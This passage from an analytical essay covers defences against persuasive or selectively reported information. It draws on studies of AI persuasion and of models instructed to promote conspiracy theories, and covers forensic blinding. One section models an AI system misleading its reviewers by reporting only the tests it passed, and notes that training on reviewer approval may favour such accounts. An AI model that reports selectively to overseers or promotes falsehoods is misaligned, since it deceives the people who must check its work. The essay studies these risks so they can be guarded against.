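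In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who were good at arguing. The strongest were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the AI still shifted opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

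The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held its speed and reply length close to the debaters'. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it persuaded people as well as the debaters who had practised against it.

This counts against the idea that these systems won by finding unusually effective combinations of facts. If they had, some of their advantage should have survived at 12 claims per conversation. But the slowed AI only matched the practised debaters, even though it made more than twice as many claims. The number of claims explains most of the difference, though the test does not rule out some skill in selection, because short messages may have kept the AI from developing its best arguments.

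Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds most convincing. If that explains the effect, the sender can replace the search in Wojtowicz's theorem by simply presenting many facts, and the receiver will respond to the ones he finds convincing.

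In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters less for someone who has to decide as soon as the conversation ends. In a separate experiment in which people could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

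These results show that a more capable sender can move people further, but not that he makes their decisions worse, because political questions and charitable gifts have no agreed right answer. Participants did seem unable to judge accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

### Models held to accurate claims

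Conspiracy theories are a better test of harm because most are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. The study's fact-checking system rated 91 percent of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief in three experiments with GPT-4o.

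| Version of the model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | Clearly false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was free to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. Instructing it to be accurate made it much worse at promoting them but left it about as good at refuting them.

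The 4.6-point figure understates how much mostly true claims can raise belief. The accurate model failed to support the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Often it began by presenting the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as the standard model's. A few of its claims were still false, but belief also rose, by 5.1 points, in the conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people with true statements, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

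These true statements made beliefs less accurate, but whether a truthful model is harmful on average depends on how often it argues for false claims. If a person is equally likely to encounter an accurate model arguing for a false theory or against it, she would end up about 3 points closer to the truth on average, because arguments against the theory move her further than arguments for it. With the standard model, the expected improvement is only half a point. On these figures, the accurate model would make beliefs less accurate on average only if it argued for the theory more than about 70 percent of the time.

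An instruction to be truthful protects the receiver when few true facts support a false theory. On political issues, though, both sides usually have plenty of true facts, which may be why the false claims in the 2025 experiments added little persuasion. The instruction should therefore help less as the number of true facts supporting a false conclusion grows.

People can also recover from a misleading conversation. After the standard model had argued for a theory, another conversation revealed the deception and corrected the false claims, and belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But this remedy requires someone who knows what was wrong with the original conversation. If every claim was true, that person has to supply the missing context.

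People were also more cautious about acting on their new beliefs. In a fourth experiment, participants wrote social media posts about the theories and said whether they would share them. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that raised belief considerably. Participants did not publish anything, but the result suggests that people's decisions may change less than their beliefs, at least when their reputation is at stake.

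The same experiment showed that developers can make a difference. Three of the four newer models followed an instruction to promote the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Participants had little indication of which kind of sender they were talking to. In the first experiment, participants' trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and it rose more when the model had promoted the theory.

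### Reviewing work through the system's own account

A person who reviews an AI system's work often has to rely on the system's description of what it did. Hackenburg et al. and Costello et al. both warn that persuasion could affect people who oversee AI systems, but neither tested any. Their participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome. An experienced reviewer who expects to find faults may be harder to persuade, although the debate over judges and juries gives reason not to assume so.

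Truthfulness protects the reviewer less than it protected the people who discussed conspiracy theories. A long program with one serious fault may contain thousands of lines that work, and the system can describe those lines accurately and at length without mentioning the fault. Every sentence she checks will be true. She relies on the system's account because she cannot inspect everything, and any account short enough to be useful must leave out most of the work, so an omission is not in itself a sign that something is wrong.

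The system can mislead her without intending to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Developers who train a system on reviewers' approval may select for persuasive accounts in a similar way. This can happen without the system solving the search problem exactly, as long as it produces many accounts and some win approval more often than others.

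Suppose that a system writes a program, runs 20 tests on it and reports ten that it passed. A sound program passes each test with probability 0.95 and a defective one with probability 0.7, and the reviewer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. If she treats the ten passes as the only tests, their likelihood ratio is

(0.95 ÷ 0.7)^10 ≈ 21

and she becomes 95 percent sure that the program is sound. But a defective program typically passes 14 of the 20 tests, so the system could almost always find ten passes to report. If it always reports ten passes when it can, the report is nearly as likely for a defective program as for a sound one. The correct ratio is about 1.02, and she should hardly change her mind.

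This is the inspector's error on a larger scale. With the inspector's payoffs of +1 for approving sound work and −4 for approving defective work, the reviewer would lose about 1.5 per program by trusting the report, but would get 0 by rejecting everything. She would have been right to trust such a report if the system had picked its ten tests at random, so she cannot determine which ratio to use from the report alone.

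The same reasoning applies to any sender who becomes better at finding favourable facts. A convincing case is strong evidence if an advocate can build one only when his claim is true, but very weak evidence if he can build one almost every time, even when every fact in it is true. A reviewer who learned to judge arguments from people with limited time and skill may keep giving a convincing case the weight it used to deserve.

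## Arranging in advance not to receive a fact

Once the reviewer has read ten favourable test results, she can do little to protect herself. Before the report arrived, she could have asked someone else to read it first, named the tests she wanted to hear about, or decided what result would be good enough.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call a conscious choice not to seek or use information "deliberate ignorance". For a bounded decision maker, not seeking a fact is much easier than not using one she already knows, because without the fact she decides with her old beliefs and has nothing to set aside.

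In an experiment by Woolley and Risen, which Golman and colleagues describe, people imagined they could order a slice of cake. About 63 percent said they would rather not know how many calories it contained. The researchers then told everyone a low, medium or high number, and higher numbers discouraged people from ordering, including those who had preferred not to know. Some of that group may have been glad to change their minds, so the result does not prove that the number influenced them against their will.

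The inspector cannot ask a colleague in advance to keep a particular remark from her if she does not know what it says. She needs a policy that sorts facts by something she can specify beforehand, such as their source, subject or time of arrival. The teacher follows such a policy when she covers the names on her students' papers.

### Protecting a decision or protecting feelings

People often avoid information for reasons unrelated to making good decisions. Golman and colleagues distinguish hedonic reasons, which concern how a fact would make someone feel, from strategic ones, which concern how it would change what she or others do. In a study by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid the result of a test for one herpes virus, and 16 percent did so for a second virus that most participants considered more serious. Avoiding the result spared them possible distress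 but left them without information that could have helped them make health decisions.

Ignorance can also help people do what they set out to do. Huck, Szech and Wenner gave people tedious tasks and told them that half would earn 1 euro per task and the other half 10 cents. When people could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, about 32 percent declined. Those who declined got as much done as those who knew they had the high rate, and more than those who knew they had the low one. They may have been harder workers anyway, but many said they didn't want a low rate to discourage them or a high one to put them under pressure.

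One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the person would still refuse the fact after her decision was final. Someone protecting her feelings may never want to know it, but someone protecting a decision no longer has a reason to refuse it and may want it as feedback. For example, a manager can avoid hindsight bias by judging a colleague's decision before learning how it turned out, then read about the outcome afterwards.

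Arranging in advance not to receive a fact is not necessarily a good decision. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, people chose between two payments to themselves and could find out for free what each choice would give another person. Only 56 percent looked. Grossman and van der Weele later found that more people look after choosing than before. Some people apparently avoid the fact so that they can choose selfishly without feeling selfish.

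People rarely seem to avoid information in order to keep their judgments accurate. Golman and colleagues know of little if any evidence that people avoid facts to escape the curse of knowledge. In the experiments with flickering pictures, some people paid for the answer that misled them. A person who does not expect a fact to mislead her will not arrange to avoid it, so an institution may have to do so for her.

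### Blinding and sequential unmasking

Blinding means withholding a fact from the person it might influence, so that she does not need two of the abilities that ignoring requires. If a remark is left out of the inspector's file, she does not have to keep her attention off it or decide as if she had never read it.

Forensic science offers some of the most detailed evidence on blinding, because examiners often learn case details they do not need for their analysis. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined pairs of prints they had judged before. They changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

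In *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, Kunkler and Roy (2023) advise examiners to avoid such information whenever they can. They suggest, for example, that an examiner comparing graffiti symbols should receive a photograph with the suspect cropped out. They also provide a short script that examiners can use before discussing a case to ask the other person not to mention confessions, eyewitness accounts or the suspect's criminal record.

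A confession is often good evidence of guilt, so an examiner who hears about it might be right more often. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this a persistent argument against blinding. But a court may also hear about the confession and count it separately. Suppose the confession has a likelihood ratio of 5 and the fingerprints, taken alone, have a ratio of 10. If they are independent, together they should multiply the odds of guilt by 50. If the examiner has already included the confession in her conclusion, the court will count it twice and multiply the odds by 250.

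The confession may also make the examiner accept weaker similarities as a match. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, William Thompson models an examiner who declares a match when the similarity between two prints exceeds some threshold. Suppose a strict examiner declares a match for 80 percent of pairs from the same finger and 0.5 percent of pairs from different fingers. She is then 160 times as likely to declare a match when the prints come from the same finger as when they don't. If a confession leads her to relax her threshold, she might declare a match for 90 percent of same-finger pairs and 3 percent of different-finger pairs, and the ratio would fall to 30. Thompson finds that lowering the threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

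Examiners need some of the facts that might bias them. A DNA analyst, for example, has to see the suspect's profile to compare it with a sample from the crime scene. *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), a letter by Dan Krane and colleagues, proposes that the analyst interpret the sample and record her interpretation before she sees the suspect's profile. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and Meissner add limits on how far she may revise that interpretation afterwards.

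In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, an error that shows why the order matters. An official investigation found that circular reasoning contributed to the mistake, because examiners had let the features of Mayfield's print guide their reading of the unclear print from the bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory began to emphasize a linear approach more, partly in response.

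The inspector could use the same method. If she recorded a probability of 0.7 from the measurements before reading the remark, she would have a record of what she thought without it. She would also have interpreted any odd measurement before the remark could make it seem harmless. But she would know only that the remark had moved her to 0.875, not that she should have stopped at 0.74. She would also need a limit on revisions, such as a rule that a remark alone cannot turn a rejection into an approval.

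### What trials of these methods found

Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, found no benefit from blinding. Expert fingerprint examiners and students received varying amounts of information about a case and then compared fingerprints and shoe prints. Withholding either the case information or only its irrelevant details had no effect on their judgments. But the details had not measurably swayed the people who read them, so there was no bias for blinding to remove. The trial is better evidence that irrelevant details do not always matter than that blinding fails when they do.

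Changing the order of information may not help when the later information is very powerful. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants determined the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide, in cases with a single gunshot wound. They relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first. Those who began with the autopsy changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances. They may have been right to, since an autopsy may reveal little about who fired the gun. But making a judgment first offers little protection against later information if people are free to change that judgment.

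Blinding seems to make more difference when a second examiner checks the first one's work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, 8 of 40 blind checks in firearms cases led to consultations because the examiners had reached different conclusions, and they resolved all eight without a third examiner. Agreement is weak confirmation when the second examiner already knows the first one's conclusion, although more disagreement does not prove greater accuracy.

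Another method hides from the examiner which item comes from the suspect. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with a line-up of several others, most from people known to be innocent. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments with novices in which these line-ups reduced the influence of suggestive information and helped to protect innocent suspects.

Laboratories have been slow to adopt these methods. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of more than 400 forensic scientists in 21 countries. Most agreed bias was a problem in their field, but few believed it affected them, and many thought they could prevent it by willpower. Some reluctance may be better founded. The Australian laboratory Forensic Science SA assessed its own risk and concluded in *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* that further measures would bring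 limited benefit.

A capable sender can sometimes get around blinding by conveying the hidden fact through something the receiver has to examine. If a teacher covers the names on students' work, a student can still write in a style the teacher will recognise. Kunkler and Roy note that this can also happen unintentionally, as when an examiner checking a threatening letter for fingerprints cannot avoid reading the threats.

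### One person rules and another decides

Courts protect jurors by having a judge hear about disputed evidence first and decide whether the jury may receive it. If she excludes it, the jurors should never learn of it, so they do not have to disregard it. Wistrich and colleagues call this the best way to keep such information from influencing jurors.

Courts exclude some evidence that closely fits the definition of harmful true information. Rule 403 of the American Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude a relevant fact if the risk that it will confuse or mislead jurors substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The rule is based on the idea that jurors may decide more accurately without the fact, which would not be true if they could simply ignore it.

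This division disappears when a judge tries a case alone. Appeal courts commonly presume that she disregards evidence she has excluded, although the experiments on judges give reason to doubt this. Some judges apply the rules of evidence more loosely in such trials, reasoning that their experience protects them. A court could restore the division by having a second judge rule on admissibility.

The second judge would take over deciding which facts to discount. She would still have to recognise misleading evidence, which might mislead her too. But she would not have to reach a verdict, so a mistaken belief about the defendant's guilt would do harm only if it affected her rulings. The experiment on searches suggests that such a belief need not affect them, since knowing what a search had uncovered barely changed judges' rulings on whether the search was justified.

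A sender can defeat the arrangement by reaching the decision maker directly. Jurors sometimes learn excluded facts from news reports or from improper comments by lawyers and witnesses. Because the roles are divided, the court can then start again with new jurors, which an inspector working alone cannot do. The sender might also persuade the person who makes the rulings. In a trial, a lawyer for the other side can object, but a manager who asks an assistant to screen a salesman's messages may have nobody to argue for blocking them.

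### Rules fixed before the case

The inspector can also decide in advance which facts will count and what result she will require. She then doesn't need to be able to tell which facts to discount in each case. Deciding in advance also helps her act as if she did not know a fact, if she follows the rule even when the fact makes her think she should do otherwise. Kunkler and Roy recommend that examiners write down their criteria for a match before a comparison, so that they can show they did not change the criteria after seeing the suspect's sample.

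Simple rules often predict well, but the evidence for this comes mainly from settings where nobody was trying to exploit them. Suppose the inspector approves a product whenever it passes the laboratory test and ignores everything else. With 90 percent of sound products and 20 percent of defective ones passing, the rule is worth 0.39. A supplier who learns the rule has a reason to work on passing the test instead of making sound products. If x is the share of defective products that pass, the rule is worth

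0.7 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × x × 4 = 0.63 − 1.2x

Once more than 52.5 percent of defective products pass, she would do better to reject everything. She might not notice the change while inspecting, because her rule excludes other evidence that could warn her, but she could notice it by following up on the products she approves. The share that turn out to be sound would have fallen from 91 to 80 percent.

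She could also choose one of several tests at random after the product arrives. The supplier would then have to prepare for all of them, and if the tests were varied enough, the cheapest way to pass might be to make the product properly. Keeping the rule secret would also help, but a supplier who sees many of her decisions may work it out.

### Answers only to questions she has asked

A receiver who accepts only answers to her own questions takes the choice of what to process away from the sender. This can prevent losses. The reviewer of the computer program lost about 1.5 per program by trusting the system when it chose which ten of its 20 tests to report.

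Suppose that she instead picks ten of the 20 tests at random and asks for their results. A sound program passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and a defective one with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Ten passes now really do have a likelihood ratio of 21. A single failure would lower the ratio to 2.6, which is too weak to justify approval, so she approves only if the program passes all ten. Before she asks, her expected result is

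0.5 × 0.60 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.028 × 4 ≈ 0.24

In both cases she might read ten true statements about passed tests, but she gains if she chose the tests and loses if the system chose them. She does even better by asking how many of the 20 tests the program failed. The answer is a single number, and if she approves programs with two failures or fewer, her expected result rises to about 0.39.

These gains depend on honest answers. Someone who refuses all unrequested statements but cannot check the answers to her questions avoids selective reporting but can still be lied to. A sender who knows her usual questions can also prepare for them, as the supplier could for the laboratory test.

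She also has to know what to ask. An inspector who asks only about tests will not learn that the factory changed its materials last week. Broad questions can help. The owner of the warehouse could have asked which suspects any witness had cleared, and the answer would have included statement 3 even if she did not know it existed. But with thousands of statements, a full answer might be too long for her to read, and she would again depend on someone to shorten it.

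### Filters and advisers

A filter is a person or system that reads messages first and decides which ones the receiver will see. Forensic laboratories sometimes give this job to a case manager, who knows about the whole investigation and passes on only what each examiner needs. A good filter replaces three of the abilities the receiver would need to ignore a fact. It chooses what she processes, decides which facts to leave out, and keeps those facts from attracting her attention. She also doesn't have to disregard the facts it removes.

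But whoever filters the messages has to read them, and so faces the inspector's original problem. An assistant who overrates the remark about the earlier batch will consider it important and pass it on. A filter therefore helps most when its mistakes differ from the receiver's, or when it can use a simpler rule than she would need.

A filter can also remove too much. Suppose half the inspector's files might contain only the weak remark, which leaves her 0.18 worse off on average, and the other half contain only the laboratory test, which leaves her 0.39 better off. A filter that stops 90 percent of the remarks prevents a loss of 0.16 per file of the first kind. If it also stops more than about 42 percent of the test results, it does her more harm than good. She may never discover this, because she doesn't see what the filter removes. Occasionally checking the discarded messages would help,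 especially if someone else did the checking.

A capable sender is harder to filter because he can try many versions of a message. If a filter stops each version nine times in ten and its mistakes are independent, at least one of ten versions will get through 65 percent of the time. Limiting each sender to one message would reduce this to 10 percent, although he could still choose the version he thinks is most likely to get through.

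An AI system might seem well suited to filtering because it can read every page of a file when the inspector doesn't have time to. It could also act as an opposing adviser that looks for facts a sender has left out. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a second conversation with a model reversed the effect of the first, but the deception was already known when the second began. In the theft, an adviser who could read all the statements would only have to show the owner statement 3.

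But an adviser's opinion is also a message that can influence the receiver. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* found that randomly assigned similarity scores, presented as the output of face-recognition technology, swayed people's judgments of faces. A receiver could limit this influence by recording her own judgment before she sees the adviser's, as in sequential unmasking. This works only if she can judge without help, and she may have wanted an adviser because she could not.

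Any policy of refusal can also discard the facts the inspector most needs. Suppose a product is sound with probability 0.85, so approving it has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. For 10 percent of products, all of them defective, the notes on earlier batches warn of a serious fault. If the inspector refuses to read the notes, she approves everything, and her expected value stays at 0.25. If she saw the warnings, she would reject those products and approve the rest, for an expected value of 0.85 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.65.

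She could keep most of this gain by asking an assistant to remove only favourable notes. The assistant would only have to tell whether a note supported approval, not how much weight it deserved. Favourable notes are also the ones that a supplier who wants approval has most reason to add. But she would still miss any favourable note strong enough to justify approving a product she would otherwise reject, and the assistant could mistakenly remove a warning that the supplier had worded as good news.
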